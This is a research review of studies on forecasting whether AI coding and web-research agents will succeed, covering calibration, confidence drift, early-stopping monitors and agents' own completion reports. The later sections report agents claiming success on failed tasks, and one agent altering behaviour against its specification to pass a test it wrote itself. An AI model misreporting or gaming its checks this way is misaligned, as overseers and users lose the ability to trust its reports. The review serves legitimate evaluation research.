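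In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) used 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, of which 994 failed. Each model tried each issue once. The main predictors used word frequencies in the agent's reasoning, commands and tool outputs after 10, 20 or 40 steps, and were trained on runs on other issues. Shi and Assunção compared them with the share of 16 other models that failed the issue, a score that uses no information from the run.

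At step 20, this difficulty score had a pooled AUROC of 0.92. Two representative predictors, which had read the run, reached 0.62 and 0.63. Of the 494,109 pairs of failed and successful runs used to compute these figures, 99.66% paired runs on different issues, so any method that recognizes hard issues will score well.

The remaining pairs compare two models on the same issue. The predictors scored about 0.60 on these pairs, while the model's identity alone gave 0.72. When the stronger model had succeeded and the weaker one had failed, the predictors ranked the pair correctly 68% or 69% of the time. When the reverse was true, they were right only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. They had apparently learned to recognize the style of weaker models more than the signs of a failing run. Shi and Assunção also added the predictors' scores to a model that already included the issue's difficulty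 and the agent's identity. In all 18 versions they tested, the change in pooled AUROC was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of 0.02.

How a user should respond to a predicted failure depends on its cause. Shi and Assunção give the example of an agent that attempts equal numbers of easy and hard issues and completes 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Nine in ten of its failures are on hard issues. An alarm that detects difficulty will catch those failures, but a second attempt would fix only 10% of them. The alarm will miss the failures on easy issues, 90% of which a second attempt would fix.

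*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated attempts by the same model, rather than attempts by different models on the same issue. Its data included 80,036 runs by three Llama models, 67,074 runs by one Qwen model, and two sets in which a single model tried each of 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times.

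In data like these, pairs of attempts at the same task make up a tiny share of all the comparisons. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues write the pooled figure as

A(pooled) = w · A(within) + (1 − w) · A(cross)

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same model and task, and A(cross) is the AUROC over all other pairs. In one of the sets with ten attempts per task, w was 0.00068. Improving the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would then raise the pooled figure by just 0.0003 if nothing else changed. A pooled AUROC on such data is almost entirely blind to the ability that a monitor needs to stop bad runs.

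Predictions made early in a run were poor at separating successes from failures on the same task. On the Llama runs, within-task AUROC was 0.517 after two turns, 0.543 after five and 0.653 after twenty. On the Qwen runs, it stayed near 0.5, or chance, for the first twenty turns, while AUROC pooled across tasks stayed around 0.66. EarlyEval, a published monitoring system, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when it could only have been recognizing tasks.

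Failures by stronger agents were also harder to detect. Across 17 models on a separate set of 134 tasks, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. This may be because weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work, while a strong agent's failed repair looks much like a successful one until the tests run.

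Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets to measure how much each kind of information helped. With 2 million tokens, an agent that tried the tasks in turn completed 53. It completed 162 when another model's success rates helped determine which tasks to try, close to the 173 possible with perfect knowledge of its own success rates. Part of this gain came from knowing each task's average token use, which a user would have to guess for a new task.

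Stopping runs early helped much less. In the other set with ten attempts per task, adding a monitor to this method of choosing tasks gave no measurable benefit. To help, the monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 at a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 at 5 million. The early monitors tested had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

### How good an advance forecast could be

Attempts at the same task look identical before they start but can end differently, so even an ideal forecaster would make some errors. Shi and Assunção estimated how much of the variation in outcomes is due to this chance, using two older Llama models that tried each of 522 issues at least four times. Differences between issues accounted for 53% of the variation, and differences between runs accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being unusually good or bad at a particular issue.

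Forecasts could therefore score well above 0.62. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each Llama run by the same model's failure rate on its other attempts at the same task, which alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945. On retail and telecom tasks with about four attempts each, the same method gave a median AUROC of 0.855. Unless SWE-bench Pro outcomes are much more random than these, luck explains little of the weakness in the agents' advance forecasts.

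The small share for model-specific strengths suggests that agents mainly misjudge how hard a task is in general. On SWE-bench Verified, general difficulty alone was enough to reach 0.92. An agent that could judge difficulty that accurately from the issue and the code would be an excellent forecaster, even without insight into its own abilities. It would still need to know how capable it is to set the average level of its forecasts correctly.

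Simple programs also struggle to predict a task's difficulty from its text. A predictor that used only the words of the issue and the name of the repository reached 0.616 on the Qwen runs. GPT-5.2-Codex, after exploring the code, reached 0.62 on SWE-bench Pro. The comparison is loose because the tasks and agents differ, but it provides no evidence that a leading model's judgement was much better than the simple predictor's.

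Other published figures are misleadingly high as a standard for agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a difficulty model that reached an AUROC of 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified from the problem statement alone, but that kind of evaluation mixes runs by agents of different abilities. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so knowing only the agent is enough to rank the runs well. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) found that this kind of AUROC was 0.715 on their own data from several test sets, even when every task received the same difficulty. The figure rose to 0.806 when each task received the average difficulty of its test set, which doesn't distinguish tasks within a set.

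An agent's internal state might still contain information about its run that an outside monitor can't see. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues looked for such information in the activations of two open models during the first ten turns. They found almost none using simple linear predictors, whose within-task AUROCs averaged 0.509 and 0.513.

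## Changing the forecast as the work proceeds

An agent learns about a task by working on it. For example, it finds or fails to find the faulty function, and its tests pass or fail. The agent should update its forecast on this evidence, but probability theory limits how a good forecaster's forecasts can change over time.

### How a good forecast moves

Suppose an agent gives a repair a 40% chance of success and is about to run a test. If the test passes, it will raise its forecast to 70%, and if the test fails, it will lower it to 10%. The present forecast of 40% is right only if the agent thinks both results equally likely. If it expected the test to pass nine times in ten, its average later forecast would be 64%, and it should be forecasting 64% already. For a rational forecaster, then, the expected next forecast equals the present one:

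E(q(t+1) | everything known at step t) = q(t)

Here q(t) is the true chance of success at step t, and E is the expected value. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) describes q(t) as the share of attempts that would succeed if the run were completed many times from the same point. q(t) can rise after a useful discovery and fall after a harmful edit, but nobody should be able to predict the direction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains that if the agent's existing knowledge makes the next change predictable, the agent should have included that change in its previous forecast.

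The average of well-calibrated forecasts over many tasks equals the success rate at every stage. If an agent completes 30% of its tasks, its mean forecast should be 30% at the start, halfway through and at the end. Forecasts for individual runs spread out around that level as evidence comes in, rising on average for runs that will succeed and falling for runs that will fail. For a calibrated forecaster with success rate r, the gap between the average forecast for successful runs and the average for failed runs equals the variance of the forecasts divided by r(1 − r). The gap is 0 when every task gets the same forecast and 1 when the forecaster knows every result.

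An agent whose opening forecasts are too high should lower them as it works, so that their average moves towards its success rate, and should lower them further on the attempts that will fail. Anyone who knew the agent's record could have predicted the average drop, which shows that the opening forecasts were wrong, but leaving them uncorrected would be worse. If the mean forecast keeps falling until it is below the success rate, the agent has become underconfident.

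Language models often break the martingale rule even when they only reason in text. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared models' beliefs at the start and end of their reasoning about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the strength of each belief. The changes were widely predictable from the starting belief, and models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On questions with known answers, the stronger this tendency was, the less accurate the conclusions tended to be.

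Their score is the slope of a line relating the change in belief to the starting belief, so it can miss a uniform drift. If an agent raised every forecast by ten points, the slope would be zero, even though the rise would be predictable. Experiments on agents have mostly looked for such a drift in the average forecast.

### Rising and falling confidence in coding runs

Barkan and colleagues expected models to forecast better as they became familiar with a task. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models on 499 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, leaving one out because of a technical fault. After each tool call, the agent estimated its chance of succeeding within its budget of 70 calls. The budget rarely limited the agents.

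All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

The Sonnet models' AUROC improved in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. The models quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to complete, which separated successes from failures. But much of that separation disappeared because their confidence also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail, when it should have fallen.

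The OpenAI models generally got better at ranking tasks by their likelihood of success as they worked. GPT 5.1 with medium reasoning was the only one whose AUROC did not rise step by step. Of all ten models, only four had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after their first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT 4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 with reasoning turned off. Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning training to encourage models to correct their course and state well-calibrated confidence, but the reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination, and some did worse.

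Confidence fell when Kaddour and colleagues gave a separate copy of the model the record of a partly completed run and asked for its forecast. They used the same 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks as before.

| Agent | Success rate | Mean forecast at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
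| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

All three average forecasts started too high and moved towards the success rate. Claude's ended ten points below it, while Gemini's was still 45 points too high three-quarters of the way through.

But the forecasts fell almost equally for successful and failed attempts. Confidence declined on 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, while the averages for successes and failures stayed within 0.05 of each other. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Claude's forecasts fell slightly more on successes (by 0.46) than on failures (by 0.38). The correlation between the change in forecast and success was weak (r = −0.20, p = 0.04), and there was no significant relationship for the other two models, so it may be a chance result.

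Claude's expected calibration error improved from 0.31 to 0.19 by the halfway point, but only because its average forecast was passing close to the success rate as it fell. Its AUROC at that point was 0.52, so its forecasts barely distinguished the runs that would succeed from those that would fail. With 100 tasks, each AUROC value could be off by about 0.13 in either direction, so neither Gemini's improvement nor Claude's decline in AUROC is well established.

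The average forecast was 58% a quarter of the way through the run, 17% at the three-quarter mark, and 61% when another copy of Claude reviewed the finished repairs. The copies had different information at each stage, but this does not justify the swings, because well-calibrated forecasts would have averaged 27% every time.

### Possible reasons for the difference

The most obvious difference is that Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned an outside reader. An agent well into a repair has chosen an approach and may interpret new evidence as supporting that approach, whereas a reader had no part in choosing it.

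The prompts also differed. Kaddour and colleagues told the reader to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had identified the root cause and whether there were signs of confusion. Successful runs also contain failed commands and abandoned ideas, and a longer record contains more of them, which could lower the forecasts for good and bad attempts alike. A partial record also lacks a finished repair, which might explain why Claude's confidence recovered once there was a complete code change to review.

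The choice of models and tasks must also matter. GPT-4o and the Sonnet models received the same kind of question on the same tasks, but their averages moved in opposite directions. Kaddour and colleagues used different models and a harder test set. Separating these explanations would require asking the working agent and an outside copy the same question at the same points in the same runs, which neither experiment did.

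A debate experiment provides separate evidence that models can become more confident in their own work without good reason. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates among ten models on policy questions. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' true chances add to 100%, and the average forecast should be 50% even when one debater is far better. The test needs no judge or answer key, so grading errors cannot explain a higher average.

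The models' average estimate of their own chance of winning the debate was 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. By the end, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance in 61.7% of the debates. When models debated copies of themselves, the average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%.

In another version, the experimenters told each model that it was facing a copy of itself and had exactly a 50% chance of winning. The forecasts averaged 50.0% at the start and 57.1% at the end. The models had started at the right level, so the rise can't have been a correction.

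Each model gave its forecast just after writing a speech and before reading the opponent's speech from the same round, so its latest arguments were still unanswered. A good forecaster would nonetheless allow for a reply it had not yet seen. Debate also differs from code repair because debaters write to persuade. The result shows that a model's confidence can rise without justification as it adds to its own case, but it can't establish why the Sonnet models' confidence rose on software tasks.

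### Web research and the last step

In web research, an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to the result only at the very end of the task. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on 200 questions from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese-language counterpart, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. The agents could search the web and read pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls. They attempted each question eight times and stated their confidence with every call.

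To compare runs of different lengths, Li and colleagues divided each run of at least 11 steps into tenths. They calculated AUROC separately for the 15 combinations of model and question set, then averaged the results. Halfway through the runs, no measure of confidence had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. At the final step, the mean AUROC for stated confidence jumped to 0.85, with values from 0.74 to 0.92 across the 15 combinations.

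Measures computed from the model's token probabilities were no better than stated confidence. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five measures did not beat stated confidence at any point.

The forecasts were also far too high. At the halfway point, confidence averaged 77%, 46 points above the success rate of 31%. By completion, mean confidence had fallen to 65%, still 34 points too high. The expected calibration error equals the gap in both cases, so the agents were too confident at every level of stated confidence. The Sonnet models grew more confident during a run, but this fall shows that not all agents do.

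Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to what they call path switching, in which an agent abandons its search direction and tries another, as agents often do. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, and its early forecasts of 70% and then 65% reflected that search. It soon dropped this direction, combined the ambassador and Nobel clues, found the right person, Francis L. Bartels, and raised its confidence to 95%.

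To count these switches, Li and colleagues searched the records for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". Checked against human labels on 200 runs, the method found about three-quarters of the switches and gave almost no false alarms. It detected at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 for every combination. By five steps after the switch, it had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. The pattern held among questions of similar difficulty.

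The evidence fits this account but does not establish it. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent is more likely to have an answer to check, and having one could make its confidence more informative even if switching played no part. The late jump also appeared on Humanity's Last Exam, where the method detected a switch in only 37% of runs, although switches may have been more common in the longer runs used for the comparison. A stronger test would compare runs with and without a recent switch at the same distance from the end.

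Li and colleagues also tested three of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where stated confidence was more informative during the run:

| Model | AUROC at 20% | At 50% | At 70% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

One suggestion is that commands have lasting effects. An agent that abandons a web search loses only the steps it used, but a command may alter files that all later work depends on. Early trouble should then predict the outcome better in command-line tasks than in web searches, and the agents did switch direction less often on Terminal-Bench than on BrowseComp.

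However, most of the advantage was already there at 20% of the run, and AUROC changed little by the halfway point. If the agents were noticing the effects of accumulating mistakes, AUROC would probably climb during the run. The agents may instead have recognized early on which terminal tasks were hard. The AUROCs compare runs across different tasks, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

### Stopping and restarting runs

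Li and colleagues compared two ways of acting on low confidence in web research. One method makes the agent stop and reconsider its plan when its confidence drops below 80% during a run. The other lets the agent finish, then restarts the whole task if its final confidence is below 90%, telling it that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers for both models tested and on all three question sets. Accuracy rose with each additional retry.

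The accuracy gain from retrying low-confidence attempts is some evidence that final confidence separates good attempts from bad ones at the same question. If confidence reflected only the question's difficulty, a fresh attempt would be no more accurate on average than the one it replaced. But part of the gain may come from telling the agent to avoid its earlier answer.

Confidence was a much poorer basis for intervening at the halfway point than at the final step. Halfway through, treating confidence below 80% as a prediction of failure caught 62% of the failures, but only 68% of the flagged runs failed. At the final step, the same threshold caught 46% of the failures, and 95% of the flagged runs failed.

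Newer commercial models also recognize failure late. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four kinds of task. They then showed each model its own runs up to each turn and asked it to estimate the resources it still needed, such as tokens, or declare that it could not finish. On runs that failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

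A yes-or-no answer is weaker evidence of overconfidence than a probability, because a model that correctly estimates a 60% chance of success will answer "possible" and be wrong 40% of the time. But the same models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them, in all 20 combinations of model and task type. Their judgements did not reliably improve as they saw more of the run. Counting every turn instead of only the first raised Gemini's score for judging feasibility by 22 points on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 12.5 points on SWE-bench.

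Even when warnings come late, ending each run when the model first said "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a completed task relative to the cost of the tokens.

Restarting a coding run partway through is harder to justify. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and agent software. They trained separate programs to predict a run's outcome from its early part, including a small language model trained on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task.

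After 20,000 tokens, these programs had a within-task AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. In the largest set, 88% of the runs still going had already executed a test command and 33% had edited code, so inactivity does not explain the result. By 60,000 tokens, AUROC had risen only to 0.56, and 77% of the runs had ended. The largest set consists of the 67,074 Qwen runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also studied, so its result is not independent confirmation. The other three sets extend the finding to more models and software.

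Good and bad attempts were not easy to tell apart, even with the official repair available. Srinivasan and colleagues compared the agent's final edits with the official repair and counted the passages changed in both. This count distinguished good attempts from bad ones with a within-task AUROC of only 0.62.

They then used the recorded runs to simulate restarts under a shared limit on tokens. In one setting, an agent with 75,000 tokens completed 28.7% of its tasks if it continued. Stopping the less promising half of the runs at 20,000 tokens and starting again reduced this to 20.7% and used slightly more tokens on average. The new attempt had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the code again. Across 224 versions of the comparison, with different limits and rules for choosing which runs to stop, continuing did better in 216 and tied exactly in seven. In the remaining one, restarting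 gained less than 0.01 percentage points and used more tokens.

Restarts succeeded in web research, where the agent had finished its attempt and the restart could use its final confidence. The coding restarts interrupted unfinished work, and keeping the edits from the interrupted run may help. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier system in which restarts that kept the edits raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarts from scratch raised it only to 66.8%.

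None of the predictors in their study used the agent's stated confidence, and a capable agent might notice signs that simple counts and a small language model miss. Still, if the early part of a coding run contains so little evidence about the attempt, a well-calibrated forecast should stay near its starting value unless the agent finds that the task is easier or harder than it seemed.

### What AUROC can hide

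AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it does not measure drift. An agent could lower every forecast by 20 points halfway through each run without changing its AUROC, but a user who stops any run with a forecast below 50% could then stop many more runs.

In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey argue that a series of forecasts can therefore look acceptable on standard measures while being badly wrong as probabilities. Their example comes from 201 runs on Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service conversations, in which the agent's stated confidence clustered around 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. They corrected these forecasts with Platt scaling, the S-shaped adjustment that Kaddour and colleagues also used, and compared them before and after.

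The correction changed AUROC by only 0.01, about a third of its standard error. The log score, which averages the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, improved by 5.67 units, or 43 standard errors. The original forecasts scored 5.66 units worse than a constant forecast of the agent's success rate, and the corrected ones scored 0.008 units better than that constant forecast. The correction fixed the scale of the probabilities, but they still contained almost no useful information about which runs would succeed.

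The size of the improvement depends partly on the scoring rule. A forecast of 1.00 on a failed run would have an infinitely bad log score, so the scorer must cap forecasts slightly below 1, and that cap affects the average. The Brier score limits the penalty for any one forecast, so it would show the same fault with a less extreme number.

Reducing each run to one average forecast can also hide errors. For example, an agent that completes half its tasks might always forecast 90% in the first half of a run and 10% in the second. Its average would be 50% on every run, which looks perfectly calibrated, even though every forecast was 40 points off. Raghu and colleagues instead apply a proper scoring rule at each step and add up the results, so errors at different steps can't cancel out.

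Evaluators also need to decide how to count runs that reach the step limit. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, 145 of Raghu and colleagues' 308 usable runs reached the limit without a recorded result. Those runs lasted about three times as long as the others, but the agent's confidence was nearly the same in both groups. If the question is whether the agent will finish within its limit, as it was for Barkan and colleagues, these runs are failures. Leaving them out would make an optimistic agent look better calibrated than it is.

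## Judging the finished work

Once an agent submits its code, whether it will pass the hidden tests is already settled. A judge who knew everything about the code and the tests would put the probability of success at 0 or 1, so any uncertainty comes from what the judge can't see or fails to notice. A forecast made before the attempt must also allow for luck in how the attempt goes.

Many runs also end with a report that the task is done, without a probability, and this is often all a user sees. Such a report is harder to score than a probability because nobody knows how sure the agent had to be before making it. An agent that reports success whenever it thinks the odds are better than even could be wrong in a third of its reports even if its probability estimates were accurate. Researchers therefore count how often these reports are false and compare that with the agent's overall failure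 rate.

Verdicts should be more accurate than forecasts because the judge can use evidence from the finished work. For a calibrated judge with success rate r, the expected Brier score is r(1 − r) minus the variance of the stated probabilities. If the judge uses the new evidence well, its probabilities spread further towards 0 and 1, so its score improves or stays the same. In the coding runs that Shi and Assunção analysed, differences between runs on the same issue accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes. No forecaster can see those differences in advance, but many should be visible in the finished code.

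In earlier experiments cited by Kaddour and colleagues, language models' answers to reasoning problems often got worse when the models tried to correct them without outside feedback. For language models, these results cast doubt on another assumption that people who plan to use AI reviewers tend to make, that checking work is easier than doing it.

### Reviews of finished repairs

Kaddour and colleagues tested the same three models on the same 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, but this time a separate copy of each model reviewed the finished repair without seeing the record of the work or the hidden tests.

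| Agent | Success rate | Mean forecast before the work | Mean verdict after it | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini's average fell by 22 points but was still 55 points too high. The other two averages barely changed. Across the three models, 72% of the failed repairs received a verdict of 0.7 or higher.

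All three AUROCs were slightly lower than for the advance forecasts, but none of the differences is statistically significant. If seeing the repair made no difference, all three would still fall by chance about one time in eight if the results were independent, which they aren't, because the models shared the same tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that seeing a finished repair makes a model's judgement worse, but it is evidence against a large improvement. The 95% intervals for the verdicts' AUROCs run from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, so both reviewers would be well short of reliable even at the top of their intervals.

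Gemini's reviews seem to have been close to a yes-or-no vote. The variance of its errors, calculated as before, is 0.65 − 0.55², or about 0.35. The outcomes account for 0.17 of this, and since its verdicts were almost unrelated to the outcomes, the remaining 0.18 must be the variance of the verdicts. That is about the maximum for numbers between 0 and 1 that average 0.77, and it requires nearly all of them to be close to 0 or 1. Gemini thus approved about three-quarters of the repairs with near certainty and rejected most of the rest just as firmly. The repairs it rejected were about as likely to be correct as those it approved.

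Faulty tests can't explain the whole result, though they could lower a good reviewer's score by giving it no credit for approving a sound repair that they wrongly reject. In an extreme case, 30 of GPT's 65 recorded failures might really be correct repairs. A perfect judge of code would then give those 30 the same high rating as the 35 recorded successes and give the other 35 failures a low one. Its AUROC would be 0.77, still above the top of GPT's interval.

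The qutebrowser task described earlier shows how a review can go wrong. The advance forecast was 45% because the agent had no way to look up the exact name of a Chromium setting. The reviewer gave the finished repair an 82% chance of success, but it failed. The reviewer had noted that the code added the new dark-mode value and limited it to the right version of the Qt software library, and concluded that the "logic seems sound".

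Any repair has to name the setting, and a reviewer with no way to look up the name can't easily tell a wrong guess from the right answer. The finished code replaced the open question of what the setting is called with a specific name, but included no evidence that the name was right. Kaddour and colleagues call this anchoring, where the reviewer judges whether the code looks plausible and stops thinking about what made the task hard.

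That explanation is reasonable for this case, but the averages give it only limited support. If plausible code generally reassured the reviewers, their verdicts should have been higher than the forecasts. GPT's rose by just 3 points and Claude's fell by 3, while Gemini's had no room to rise. Jumps of 37 points must have been rare, or drops on other tasks must have cancelled them. Anchoring could still have weakened discrimination without changing the average, if it raised verdicts on bad repairs while other considerations lowered them on good ones. Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs is a more direct test, and its effect differed from model to model.

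### Why research answers may be easier to judge

Web research agents judged their results much better. Li and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.85 at the final step, although the agents' confidence was still far too high. *AREX* (2026) provides further evidence from another web research agent. In two versions of the agent, 55% and 61% of wrong answers had a confidence below 60 out of 100.

The most obvious explanation is that an agent can check a research answer against the question. In the search for the headmaster who became an ambassador, for example, an agent that has found a name can check that person against each clue, and an agent that has found nobody who fits has a clear sign that it failed. But a coding agent nearly always has some repair to submit, whether or not it is right, and can't see the tests that will be used to grade it.

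But hidden tests can't be the whole explanation. Agents don't see the tests on Terminal-Bench either, yet the three models that Li and colleagues tried there had final AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.87. In both settings, the agent that did the work judged its own result, with every search, command and error message still in its context. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer had only the finished code and couldn't run it.

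Having done the work may therefore help, but direct evidence is limited. On one model's BrowseComp runs, the agent's own final confidence had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for a second model that monitored the run for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. The comparison is uneven because the second model never saw the final answer. On SWE-bench Verified, where Barkan and colleagues did question the working agent, most models were no better at distinguishing success from failure after submitting than at the start, within the margin of error. Several Claude Sonnet models improved when asked to reflect on what they had submitted, but this mostly reversed a decline during the run.

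The high figure for web research may also come partly from agents recognizing hard questions, which doesn't require judging the answer. Two of Hathidara's untrained agents had an AUROC of about 0.8 across household chores, but 0.66 and 0.45 among attempts at the same chore.

Li and colleagues' data suggest that difficulty has a smaller effect in web research. They sorted BrowseComp questions into three groups by how many of one model's eight attempts at each question had succeeded. Within each group, confidence measured five steps after the agent's last change of direction had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.82. Difficulty still varies somewhat within such broad groups, but the agent kept most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

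### Reports that the task is done

An agent can misreport its success even when the evidence is on the screen. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten websites built for tasks such as filling in forms and updating records. The models attempted 149 tasks on the normal sites and again under six kinds of disturbance, including distorted layouts, pop-up windows and clicks that sometimes failed. An agent could end a run by declaring it done or failed, and a script then checked the state of the site.

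Even on the normal sites, the agents claimed more successes than they had achieved. They overclaimed most when the sites required a double click instead of the usual single click, claiming up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. At that ratio, at least 81% of the claims were false, even if the agent claimed every task it had completed.

The ratio exaggerates the change in the agents' behaviour, because it rises whenever real successes become rarer. An agent that claimed 60 successes on every version of the sites would go from a ratio of 1.5 to one of 5 if its real successes fell from 40 to 12. Still, the agents did not reduce their claims in proportion to their real successes, which is a serious fault because they had the information they needed to notice the problem. They received screenshots and the code of each page, and a single click on the altered sites visibly selected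 an item without opening it. Graduate students completed every task on the same sites in about eight steps on average.

Those models date from 2025, but newer ones also make false reports. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tested nine models on 69 programming projects, each with 5 to 15 successive steps. Each step is a substantial request, such as upgrading an interpreter to the next version of its language, and has a time limit of two to four hours. The agent builds on its own earlier code, and a step passes only if it meets every requirement in a set of mostly hidden checks.

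Agents rarely failed because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the nine models, the median failed step left 77 to 93 minutes unused. To find out why agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 2,157 final reports without being told which model had written them or whether the step had passed. A second round of labelling on some of the reports agreed with the first 94.5% of the time.

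In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, it named a specific problem and stopped anyway. It blamed the time limit in 3%, and the remaining 19% had no final report.

Agents gave the same unqualified report in 73% of the steps that passed, so the report carries little information. Across all nine models, 65% of steps failed. Among steps that the agent reported complete without naming a shortcoming, 57% failed. The paper gives both rates for three of the models:

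| Model | Share of all its steps that failed | Share that failed among steps it reported complete with no shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

The last column is the chance that an unqualified report of success is wrong, not the share of failures that the agent conceals. This chance depends heavily on how often the model fails. Comparing the odds of failure before and after such a report shows how informative the report is, separately from the failure rate. The odds fall by about half for Opus 5.5 (from 43:57 to 26:74), about 40% for Fable 5.1 and a quarter for Grok 4.7. If Grok's reports had been as informative as those of Opus, about 74% of the steps it called complete would still have failed. The difference between 26% for Opus and 82% for Grok therefore comes mostly from the quality of the work and less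 from the quality of the reporting.

The two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, named a problem in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, respectively, while no other model did so in more than 37%. A user of Opus 5.5 would learn of most failures by reading the final report, but about one in four reports without caveats would still be wrong.

The grading is strict, so some of the false reports are less wrong than they sound. In 18 of the projects, the agent has to make a software library run faster than a reference solution. In 88% of the steps that failed in these projects, the code produced correct output but was too slow. An agent that had made the code several times faster might reasonably have called the job complete.

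Other failures came from agents checking their work against their own expectations. Agents typically stopped once the public tests and their own tests passed, but an agent that misreads a specification will write tests with the same mistake. While building a layout engine for web pages, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the sizes of floating elements wrong. Two of the public tests covered this, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. In a mail-server project, Qwen 3.8 Max had the correct specification in its workspace but reversed the order of a command's arguments to pass a test it had written.

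Successful runs of the same steps more often used an independent standard. On a project to implement the TLS security protocol, Opus 5.5 found and built an existing conformance suite and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failing run by Gemini 4 Argon tested against only one other program. These are selected cases, and Zeng and colleagues don't say how common each pattern was. They fit the contrast with web research, where the clues in the question give the agent a standard it did not write itself.

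### How agents and people rate their own results

Asking an agent to score its work gives a finer measure than a bare report. In the self-ratings mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work. Those ratings come from ProgramBench, a set of tasks in which agents rebuild programs from their compiled form and documentation. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* explains that the agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agent rated its finished work from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the rating with the program's test score. The rating therefore estimates partial credit, not the probability of success.

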